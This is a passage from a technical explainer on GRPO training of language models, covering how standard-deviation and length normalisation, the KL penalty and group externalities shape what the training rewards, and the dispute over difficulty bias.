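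Suppose the checker is noisy and marks answer A correct with probability $a$ and answer B with probability $b$. If the marks are independent, A wins a comparison with probability $a(1-b)$ and loses with probability $b(1-a)$. The difference is

$$a(1-b)-b(1-a)=a-b$$

which is also the difference between their average rewards. The result survives correlated mistakes, because the chance that both answers are marked correct cancels in the subtraction. Circles like the one above are impossible here, since $a-b$, $b-c$ and $c-a$ cannot all be positive.

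In larger groups, an answer still always gets a higher advantage if it is marked right than if it is marked wrong, given the same marks for the rest of the group. So if marks are independent, the answer that the checker accepts more often has the higher average advantage at every group size. Because a right mark always beats a wrong one by the same amount, there are no small wins to enlarge or big losses to shrink when dividing by the group's standard deviation.

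### An answer that wins more often but scores less

With graded scores, however, an answer can have a lower mean and still win most comparisons. Suppose answer A always scores 0.6, while answer B scores 0.7 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B's mean is 0.42, but it beats A 60% of the time.

In a group of two with one A and one B, B outscores A 60% of the time, so GRPO gives B an average advantage of $0.6-0.4=+0.2$ and A an average of −0.2. Mean-centring alone would instead favour A, because B's average score is 0.42 and A's is 0.6. B's average advantage would be half the difference, $(0.42-0.6)/2=-0.09$, and A's would be +0.09. If both answers are B and they score 0.7 and 0, B receives both +1 and −1, which cancel. With no KL penalty, the standardized updates lead on average to a model that always answers B. If the model started with an even mix of A and B, its average reward falls from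 0.51 to 0.42.

Larger groups help, though less than the large-group formula suggests. Suppose the model nearly always answers A, and one B turns up in a group of eight. If the seven As score equally, B's advantage is $\pm\sqrt7\approx\pm2.65$, whether its score differs from theirs by 0.1 or 0.6. B scores above A 60% of the time, so its average advantage is about +0.53 and it becomes more common. Once groups often contain two or more Bs, the Bs that score zero pull down B's average advantage. In a group with six As and two Bs, a B that scores 0.7 gets only +0.79, while one that scores 0 gets −2.61. For groups of eight, the average updates balance when the model answers B about 19% of the time. That share shrinks towards zero as groups grow, whereas mean-centring alone drives it to zero at any group size.

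Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gives a more extreme example. One action always earns 0, and the other earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second action wins 90% of comparisons, but its mean reward is −1.1. In Yu's simulations of this kind of choice, GRPO with division by the standard deviation settled on the option with the lower mean in all 20 runs. Only training with the unnormalized advantage led to the option with the higher mean.

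Whether it is a mistake to count wins and ignore the size of the scores depends on what the scores measure. If a score of −20 stands for a real loss twenty times as large as the usual gain, ignoring its size is clearly wrong. Counting wins is easier to defend when the scores come from a reward model trained on preferences, because the gaps between those scores may mean little.

Forecasting is a practical case where the sizes do matter. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model sometimes forecasts 70% and sometimes 100%. Training scores each forecast by its squared error once the outcome is known:

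| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error if the event happens | 0.09 | 0 |
| Squared error if it does not | 0.49 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the lower average error, but the overconfident one scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Larger groups don't fix this, because the large-group limit assumes independent scores, and here one outcome determines the score of every forecast in the group. If only these two forecasts occur, each mixed group contains two different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them.

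*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this bias in training. GRPO produced overconfident predictions of chance outcomes when it divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, and calibrated predictions when it did not. In the paper's analysis, the bias also grows as the policy becomes more overconfident.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent, adds that dividing by the standard deviation can cause errors other than overconfidence. The division gives an outcome more weight when the group's scores under that outcome are close together, so the training target stays correct only if the spread is the same under every outcome. Otherwise the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. *AlphaBet* keeps the mean-centring and drops the division.

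### What the KL penalty adds

The reward term determines which answers gain probability, and the penalty limits how much they can gain. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, as in the derivation of DPO. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO departs from this rule in two ways.

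The average advantage $\mathcal P_G(o\mid\pi)$ replaces the reward. It depends on the policy's other answers, so the stationary policy appears on both sides of the equation that defines it.

The second difference comes from the penalty formula, $x-\log x-1$ with $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Shao and colleagues chose it as an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its average equals that quantity when the new and old policies coincide. But training uses the formula's gradient, which for a fixed sample is $(1-x)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This leaves out how changing the model also changes which answers it generates. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this gradient equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

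Setting the total gradient to zero gives the stationary policy:

$$\pi(o)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1-u(o)},\qquad u(o)=\frac{\mathcal P_G(o\mid\pi)}{\beta}$$

With the usual direction of the divergence, the multiplier would be $e^{u}$, followed by rescaling. The two multipliers are close when $u$ is near zero and very different elsewhere. At $u=0.9$, GRPO multiplies an answer's reference probability by 10, while the exponential multiplies it by about 2.5. At $u=-9$, GRPO leaves a tenth of the reference probability, while the exponential leaves about one part in 8,000. GRPO's penalty therefore tends to leave poor answers with more probability. It also limits good answers, since $u$ must stay below 1, which means an answer's average advantage must stay below $\beta$.

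This formula treats an answer as a single unit. GRPO's penalty works token by token, so the formula applies directly only to one-token answers.

Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation for a question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is better. For groups of two,

$$\pi(a)=\frac12\left(1-\frac\beta\gamma+\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac\beta\gamma\Big)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)$$

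where $\gamma$ is the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that it loses. For very large groups,

$$\pi(a)=\frac{2\beta^2\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+1+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

These formulas make it possible to separate the effect of the reward term from that of the penalty. Let $a$ always be right and $b$ always wrong, so that $\gamma=1$, and let the reference model choose $a$ 20% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the stationary probability of $a$ is:

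| | GRPO's penalty | Usual KL direction |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of two | 0.447 | 0.405 |
| Very large groups | 0.670 | 0.681 |

Changing the penalty moves the result by at most 0.04, while going from pairs to very large groups moves it by more than 0.2, so the reward term matters much more, at least in this case. Pairs give a lower result because their average advantages equal those from mean-centring with an exact baseline, whereas large groups divide by a standard deviation below 0.5.

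Setting $\beta=1$ makes the differences visible, but common settings are much lower. At 0.04, the default in the TRL library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper, a reference probability of 1% rises to 96.0% with groups of two and 99.8% with very large groups. The reference model then has almost no influence, provided that it gives the right answer a nonzero probability.

The large-group formula contains no $\gamma$, and Vojnovic and Yun conclude that only the order of the two expected rewards matters. That is true if each answer always gets the same score. Their calculation leaves out randomness in a given answer's score, which adds to the standard deviation. Suppose a noisy checker accepts $a$ 51% of the time and $b$ 49% of the time, with $\beta=0.04$ and a reference probability of 20% for $a$. The formula gives $a$ a stationary probability of 99.9%, but the probability is about 45%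 once the standard deviation includes the noise.

### Mroueh's recursion for the success rate

Mroueh follows the success rate through repeated rounds of training instead of looking only for the end point. The analysis uses right-or-wrong rewards, large groups and the usual KL direction. In each round, the policy from the previous round sets the advantages, and the new policy is the exact maximizer of reward minus penalty. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate on a question, the rate after round $n$ is

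$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$, $\beta=1$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the success rate goes from 0.20 to 0.75 in the first round, then to 0.72, 0.70 and 0.69, and settles at about 0.68. Without the division, the square root disappears from the formula. The model then reaches about 0.40 in the first round and stays there.

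The gap arises because dividing the rewards by the standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by $\sigma$. At a success rate of 0.68, $\sigma$ is 0.47, so the penalty is less than half as strong as it would be with $\beta$ alone. It weakens further as the model becomes more consistent. In this example, a model that somehow got above a success rate of about 0.935 would continue to nearly 1 instead of returning to 0.68.

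Mroueh proves that if the recursion settles, it settles above the reference success rate, but it doesn't always settle. With $\beta=5$ and a reference rate of 0.001, the first round raises the success rate to 0.35 and the second drops it back to 0.0015, because the division gives successes a very large weight when they are rare but not once they are common. These swings depend on fully maximizing the objective in every round, which a few gradient steps don't do.

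In an experimental test, Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, with $\beta=0.1$ and groups of 16. After one pass through the data, its average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate climbed quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on questions that the reference model never solved.

This is weak support for the recursion. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula predicts a success rate of almost 100% on any question that the reference model solves at least 1% of the time, with or without the division. Training moved the success rate towards the predicted values, but any method that raises the success rate would do the same. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to statistical and computational errors.

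### When the answers affect each other's rewards

Even mean-centring changes the objective when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. To work out the change, Gao and colleagues split an answer's influence into two parts. Its *own value*, $\text{own}(o)$, is the reward that it can expect for itself. Its *externality*, $\text{ext}(o)$, is the total reward that the other $G-1$ answers can expect when $o$ is in their group. The gradient of the group's average reward gives both parts the same weight:

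$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\text{own}(o)+\text{ext}(o)\big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]$$

Subtracting the average reward of the other answers, as the leave-one-out baseline does, gives instead

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(o)-\frac{\text{ext}(o)}{G-1}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o)\Big]$$

Subtracting the group mean does not change the direction of the expected policy update. With an ordinary checker, an answer does not affect the other answers' rewards, so the externality (the term for that effect) is constant and drops out.

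The minus sign weakens a bonus for differing from the other answers. The bonus that an answer brings to the rest of the group is as large as the one it earns itself, so the true gradient counts it twice. GRPO counts it $1-1/(G-1)$ times. The fraction of the proper weight that remains is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

or 0 for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight. It never reaches one half. A trainer can compensate by tripling the bonus in groups of four, but no increase helps in groups of two. Nor does any increase fully repair rewards that multiply an answer's quality by its distance from the others.

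Gao and colleagues' remedy, *Team-GRPO*, credits each answer with what it adds to the group. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set of answers $S$, computed as if $S$ were the whole group. Then

$$A_i=R(\text{group})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without }o_i)$$

The second term does not depend on $o_i$, so it is a valid baseline, and the average update follows the true gradient. For rewards built from pairwise distances, the calculation needs no extra model calls. With only two answers, removing one leaves the other with nothing to be compared with, so the method estimates the baseline from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch.

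The first test of the theory used a task where the policy could be read exactly. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for picking something different from the rest of its group. The mix that maximizes the group's reward is roughly 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. Team-GRPO came close to this mix at every group size. GRPO put all its probability on the best option with groups of two, 88% with groups of four and 80% with groups of eight. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction, the total error across the four probabilities was at most 0.018.

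The second test was the task of matching human survey answers. An answer earns more if many people in the given country give it, and less if the others in its group give it too. In pairs the penalty for coinciding cancels, which leaves only popularity. The untrained model's squared error was 0.197, and after training the errors on unseen questions were:

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
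|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Mean-centring and division | 0.508 | 0.207 | not reported |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group does not account for externalities and reached 0.131. It did better than GRPO by not comparing answers within the group.

The third test used open-ended requests and rewarded quality multiplied by diversity. With groups of two, mean-centred GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. But the average quality of its first attempt rose from 7.58 to 9.04, compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO, so it may be better for a user who reads only one answer. These results are averages over three runs on one base model.

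The bonus cancels in pairs with or without division by the standard deviation, so the division is not the source of the problem. In larger groups, the division adds its own distortion, which follows no simple pattern. On the four-option task, it lowers the predicted share of the best option from 0.875 to 0.686 with groups of four and from 0.792 to 0.713 with groups of eight, but makes almost no difference with groups of six.

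However, maximizing the group's total reward is sometimes the wrong goal. Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, rewards each image by how often it beats the others in its group. Every win for one image is a loss for another, so the group's total reward is constant and its true gradient is zero. Team-GRPO would therefore learn nothing from this reward on average. GRPO does learn from it, with the signal multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, which is appropriate here because the designer wants the images to compete.

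## Which questions get more weight, and is that a bias?

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's average update on every question raises the success rate. But dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question in the training set counts. Two groups of researchers call this a difficulty bias but describe it in opposite ways.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They point out that the answers to a very easy or very hard question nearly all get the same score, so the group's standard deviation is small and dividing by it makes the advantages large. They write that such questions "are given higher weights during policy updates". Reinforcement learning more often normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which divides every question's rewards by the same number and so leaves the questions' relative weights unchanged. Li and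 colleagues instead complain that GRPO gives "disproportionately small weights" to questions that are too easy or too hard.

Both statements are correct, because the two groups are measuring different things.

### The size of an update and the value of an improvement

Li and colleagues find that, in large groups, the coefficient on the contrast between right and wrong answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. It peaks at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. They consider this wasteful. They argue that if a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, training should make use of that success, and that a model that solves a problem nine times out of ten still has a mistake to correct.

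Liu and colleagues measure the update against the gradient of the success rate. As in the derivation of the arcsine objective, the expected contrast is $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, so one can write the same average update in two ways:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\times\,\text{contrast}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\times\,\nabla p$$

The factor on the right is the *difficulty weight*, the rate at which GRPO's objective increases with the question's success rate. It is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 2, and reaches 4.6 at $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$. Without the division, it is 1 at every success rate.

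The two measures disagree because $\nabla p$ is itself small at the extremes. Suppose a question has one parameter $\theta$ of its own, and $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of $p$ is then $p(1-p)$, so a small change in $\theta$ moves the success rate about five times as far at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.05$. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove something similar for a wider class of simplified models, where the length of $\nabla p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. GRPO's difficulty weight rises towards the extremes, but more slowly than the response of the success rate falls. In the one-parameter case, this gives:

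| Success rate | Response of $p$ to its parameter | Difficulty weight | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

The size of the update is the product of the two columns before it. A question at $p=0.05$ gets 44% of the update that an even-odds question gets. Without the division, the size is given by the second column alone, and the same question gets only 19%. The division therefore shifts weight towards very easy and very hard questions, as Liu and colleagues object. These questions still get smaller updates than those of middling difficulty, which is what Li and colleagues object to.

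By Li and colleagues' own measure, Dr. GRPO weights questions more unevenly than GRPO does. The coefficient at $p=0.5$ is 2.3 times the coefficient at $p=0.05$ in GRPO and 5.3 times in Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues derive the coefficient $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO and write that it mitigates the imbalance between questions without removing it. Its curve looks flatter than GRPO's only because all its values are lower. A higher learning rate would undo that difference, but it wouldn't change the ratio between questions, which is what determines the imbalance.

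The two remedies accordingly pull in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues stop dividing by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues remove the coefficient on the contrast altogether, which amounts to dividing the centred rewards by the variance. Here is how a question at $p=0.05$ then compares with one at $p=0.5$, in large groups:

| Centred rewards divided by | Coefficient on the contrast | Difficulty weight |
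|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | 0.19 times | equal |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.44 times | 2.3 times |
| Variance (Li and colleagues' remedy) | equal | 5.3 times |

Each camp's cure makes the other camp's complaint worse, and GRPO lies between them.

Li and colleagues tested their diagnosis by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that lacks the coefficient. The altered version more quickly increased the share of questions that the model always solved and reduced the share that it never solved. This is some evidence for giving more weight to very easy and very hard questions. But the coefficient never exceeds 0.5, so removing it also at least doubles the raw update on every question. Some of the speed could come from these larger steps, unless the optimizer rescaled them.

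### Small groups weaken the effect

The figure of 4.6 describes very large groups. For groups of practical size, one can calculate the difficulty weight from Davis and Recht's formula for the slope of the objective:

| Group size | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.06 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.47 | 1.33 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 1.69 | 3.87 |
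| 64 | 1.98 | 4.34 | 2.19 | 7.94 |
| Large-group limit | 2.00 | 4.59 | 2.29 | none |

With eight answers per question, a small improvement on a question at $p=0.05$ counts a third more than the same improvement at $p=0.5$. With infinitely many answers, it would count 2.3 times as much.

The last column is $\sqrt{G-1}$, the upper limit on a question's weight, however hard the question is. The limit exists because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sampled scores rather than the true standard deviation. When the model almost never solves a question, nearly every mixed group contains exactly one correct answer, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. With groups of eight, GRPO gives almost the same weight to an improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% as to one from 1% to 1.1%, while the large-group objective would give the first about 2.6 times as much weight.

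The same limit affects another argument for dropping the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. With right-or-wrong scores and groups of eight, the smallest standard deviation in a mixed group is 0.331 and the largest advantage is 2.65, which seems unlikely to cause instability. The warning matters more for graded rewards, because the scores in a group can be nearly equal and the division still enlarges their differences to the same scale as in other groups.

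### How much of the training signal moves?

The practical effect also depends on how many extreme questions the training set contains. Bay and Yearick estimated it from the success rates recorded in Big-Math. They gave each problem an update of size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it, and then worked out the share of the total that went to each range of difficulty:

| Problems | Without division | With division |
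|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Success rate from 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

By this measure, the division nearly doubles the extreme problems' share, a rise of eleven points, but these figures are for large groups. When Bay and Yearick simulated training with groups of eight, the extreme problems received 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it, a difference of less than three points.

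These percentages all assume that the contrast between right and wrong answers has the same length for every question, so they don't measure gradients in a language model.

Over 150 steps in the simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the 6,000 questions to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. There are two reasons to discount this apparent evidence for the division.

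Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens every update, because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5. It doubles the update from an evenly split group of eight and triples the update from a group with one success. If both methods used the same learning rate, doubling it for Dr. GRPO would have closed part of the gap. Only the remaining factor of 1.5 for the group with one success is related to difficulty.

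The more basic problem is that the simulated policy has a separate parameter for each question, so training on one question cannot affect the others. Extra weight on hard questions therefore doesn't hurt performance on the rest, and both methods would eventually solve every question. In a language model, the questions share parameters, so training on one can help or hurt performance on others.

### Is the advantage itself biased?

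Another claim of bias concerns the subtraction. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO's centred reward, $r-k/G$, with the ideal one, $r-p$, where $p$ is the true success rate. They consider only mixed groups because unanimous groups produce no update.

Take a question that the model solves 5% of the time, and groups of eight. A mixed group contains at least one correct answer, so its share of correct answers is at least 12.5%, always above the true rate. Averaged over mixed groups, the share is

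$$\mathbb{E}\big[k/G\mid\text{mixed}\big]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

which here is 14.9%. GRPO subtracts too much, so the advantages come out too low. On an easy question the same argument runs the other way, and they come out too high. Yang and colleagues prove that the average error has this sign at every success rate except 0.5, where it vanishes. Below $p=1/G$ and above $p=1-1/G$, the error has the same sign in every single mixed group. They conclude that GRPO learns too little from hard questions and exploits easy ones too much.

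The theorem is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Over all groups, unanimous ones included, the share of correct answers averages $p$, so the average error is zero, as Yang and colleagues state. The mean-centred update averages $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$ on every question, hard or easy, so it is unbiased up to a constant factor.

Their own formula for correct answers shows where the apparent shortfall comes from:

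$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\mid\text{correct, mixed}\big]=\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}$$

At $p=0.05$ this is 0.831, while the ideal advantage is 0.95. The ratio is 0.875, or seven eighths, the same factor that separates mean-centring from the leave-one-out baseline. At $p=0.5$ the ratio is 0.882, so correct answers to hard and medium questions lose nearly the same fraction of their ideal advantage.

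In mixed groups, incorrect answers to the hard question get an advantage of −0.145 instead of the ideal −0.05. But 70% of the incorrect answers are in groups where every answer is wrong, and those get zero. The average over all incorrect answers is therefore −0.044, again seven eighths of the ideal.

Hard questions also get more weight if only mixed groups are counted. The average update from a mixed group is 2.6 times $\nabla p$ at $p=0.05$ and 0.88 times $\nabla p$ at $p=0.5$. But only 34% of groups are mixed on the harder question, compared with 99% on the other, and this cancels the difference. The difference still cancels when unanimous groups are discarded, as in *DAPO*, provided that the trainer replaces them with newly drawn questions instead of resampling the same ones. Hard questions then enter the final batch less often but count for more when they do, so the average update keeps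 its direction, though it becomes longer.

### A correction that changes the weights

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps an estimate $C$ of the model's overall accuracy and updates it after each batch. It multiplies the advantage of a correct answer by $e^{C-k/G}$ and that of an incorrect answer by $e^{k/G-C}$, along with a constant. If $C=0.5$ and one answer in eight is correct, the correct answer's advantage grows by 45% and each incorrect answer's shrinks by 31%. If seven of the eight are correct, the one incorrect answer's advantage grows by 45%.

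These multipliers depend only on whether an answer is correct and on how many answers in its group are correct. Davis and Recht's result therefore also applies to HA-DW, provided there is no length normalization and only one step per batch. The average update still raises the success rate on each question, and only the difficulty weight is new. The same kind of calculation as before, with groups of eight and $C=0.5$, shows that a question at $p=0.05$ counts 1.81 times as much as one at $p=0.5$, compared with 1.33 times under plain GRPO. HA-DW's inventors present it as removing a bias, but it increases the extra weight on hard questions that Liu and colleagues call a bias.

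It does seem to help. Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 questions from MATH. They added HA-DW to GRPO, to *DAPO*'s method and to GSPO, a variant that computes probability ratios for whole answers. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and the average over two programming benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4. For GRPO alone, the mathematics averages were:

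| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, HA-DW gained 3.4 points on the two hardest levels of MATH-500 and made little difference on the easier ones. This is evidence that more weight at the extremes helped in this setting, which Li and colleagues also argue from their experiment. It is weaker evidence that the bias exists, although Yang and colleagues read it as indirect evidence of that. The running estimate seems to matter less than the rest of the method, since fixing $C$ at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave averages between 47.8 and 48.1 with the same model and kept most of the gain over plain GRPO.

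### The division as a choice of step size

The best-known defence of the division is that the arcsine scale makes the estimated success rates of different questions about equally noisy. Bay and Yearick describe the extra weight on extreme questions as the downside of equalizing the noise. But equal noise is not an advantage in itself, because the signal from an unevenly split group is still weaker.

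Ge and colleagues defend the division more specifically, as a way to choose how far to move on each question. A gradient gives the slope at the current parameters, and *curvature* measures how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule makes the step inversely proportional to the largest curvature that could occur along it.

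Their analysis uses a simplified policy, in which every answer has a fixed list of features and the parameters only set how much each feature counts. Each question has one correct answer. Under these assumptions the curvature of a question's success rate is at most

$$4X^2\,p(1-p)$$

where $X$ bounds the size of the features. The success rate is nearly flat as a function of the parameters when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so longer steps should be safe there.

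Taken alone, this bound would be a reason to divide by the variance, as Li and colleagues in effect do. But a step changes $p$, and the curvature can rise during the step. Ge and colleagues therefore bound the curvature in a neighbourhood of the current parameters. Within a distance of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/X$, the curvature is at most $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is proportional to the standard deviation. At the learning rate they choose, a GRPO step covers at most 80% of that distance, so the bound holds throughout the step. This is a reason to divide by the standard deviation in particular.

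They also compare guarantees for REINFORCE and GRPO. Each theorem gives an upper bound on the smallest gradient reached within $T$ steps. GRPO's bound equals REINFORCE's multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over questions and steps, so GRPO has the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4. A question with a constant success rate has a standard deviation below 0.4 if the rate is below 20% or above 80%. If the model solved every question half the time at every step, GRPO's bound would be 25% larger than REINFORCE's.

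Upper bounds are weak evidence of which method is faster. A small gradient also doesn't mean that the model has learned to solve the question, since questions it never solves have almost no gradient either. In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor in the bound ended at 0.47, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 0.19. But most of the variation across questions in that run was between solved and unsolved ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the standard deviation cannot take advantage of this variation, because all the answers to a solved question get the same reward, which produces no update.

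Two of their measurements test the picture more directly. In a language model, a question's reward variance had a correlation of 0.41 with a standard proxy for curvature at the same point in training, so the two are only loosely related. They also measured the angles between the gradients of different questions while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The gradients were nearly perpendicular at the start and became less so as training went on.

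The second measurement matters because the theorem about GRPO assumes that the gradients of different questions stay perpendicular, so that an improvement on one question has no effect on any other. Under that assumption, the difficulty weight can only change how fast each question improves, as in Bay and Yearick's simulation, and it makes sense to call it a step size. When the gradients conflict, the weight also determines which question improves at the other's expense.

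Ge and colleagues avoid the assumption by changing the method. Their variant, IS-GRPO, draws each question with probability proportional to its current standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and then applies GRPO's normalized gradient, halved. Its average update is

$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla p_i}{2\sigma_i}=\frac{1}{2\sum_j\sigma_j}\sum_i\nabla p_i$$

IS-GRPO divides by the standard deviation exactly as GRPO does, but it samples extreme questions less often, so the standard deviations cancel and the update points along the gradient of the average success rate. It therefore has no difficulty bias in Liu and colleagues' sense. Ge and colleagues prove their guarantee that doesn't require perpendicular gradients for this variant. Ordinary GRPO samples questions evenly, so it keeps the changed weights and has no such guarantee in their paper.

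### Biased relative to what?

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Whether an estimate is biased therefore depends on the choice of that quantity, and the papers in this dispute use different ones. In GRPO with groups of eight, an improvement on a question at $p=0.05$ counts 1.33 times as much as an equal improvement on an easier question at $p=0.5$.

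| If training should raise | The harder question should count | GRPO with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate | equally | over-weights it |
| The average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2.3 times as much | under-weights it |
| The average log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 5.3 times as much | under-weights it |

Liu and colleagues aim for the first goal. GRPO itself approaches the second as its groups get larger. Li and colleagues never state their goal as a function of the success rate, but giving every question the same contrast amounts to the third.

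Most benchmarks report the average success rate, which is a reason to treat it as the default objective. That reason is weakened by the fact that benchmarks measure success on new questions, while training uses old ones. The makeup of the training set also affects the weights. Including every hard problem twice doubles its weight under Dr. GRPO, and people usually call that data selection, not bias.

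GRPO's weighting may not suit someone who wants to favour hard questions, because it is symmetric. A question that the model solves 95% of the time gains as much as one that it solves 5% of the time. Dividing by the mean, as MaxRL does, favours only the hard ones.

A faulty checker also does the most harm on hard questions. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. If the model solves a question half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it solves the question 1% of the time, only about half of the accepted answers are right, and extra weight on that question reinforces the wrong answers along with the right ones.

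A trainer may also change the question weights unintentionally by changing the number of answers sampled per question. With Dr. GRPO, sampling more answers makes the update less noisy without changing the objective. With GRPO, going from 8 answers to 64 also raises the relative weight of the question at $p=0.05$ from 1.33 to 2.19, so an experiment on group size changes both the noise and the objective.

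## Does dividing by length favour long wrong answers?

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in an answer, which changes how much the answers to one question count relative to each other. Liu and colleagues argue that this second division encourages a model to write longer wrong answers. They suspect it causes part of the growth in answer length that often occurs during reinforcement learning, which many researchers take as a sign of deeper reasoning.

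In the group with two correct answers out of eight, each incorrect answer has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token −0.0029 in a 200-token answer and −0.00029 in a 2,000-token answer. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, which gives +0.0087 and +0.00087 per token at the same lengths. The checker gave both wrong answers zero, but the update penalizes each token of the short one ten times as much. It also rewards each token of the short correct answer ten times as much. GRPO therefore treats answers with the same score differently according to their length, although nobody specified a preference about length.

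An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. Averaging divides that gradient by 200 for the shorter wrong answer and by 2,000 for the longer one. The total weight on a wrong answer is still −0.58 at either length, so in one sense the rule treats all answers alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* remarks that this seems the best choice at first, because a trainer cares about outcomes, not individual tokens.

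### What the average update favours

Dividing an answer's gradient by its length has the same effect as dividing its advantage by its length. Suppose a model gives a right answer of 600 tokens 25% of the time, and wrong answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens 37.5% of the time each. Suppose also that training can adjust the probability of each whole answer separately. In large groups the advantages are again +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for the wrong ones, so after the division they become +0.0029, −0.0029 for the short wrong answer and −0.00029 for the long one. Their average, weighted by probability, is about −0.0005. The long wrong answer's divided advantage is above this average, so the update makes that answer more probable. Without the division, both wrong answers would lose probability equally.

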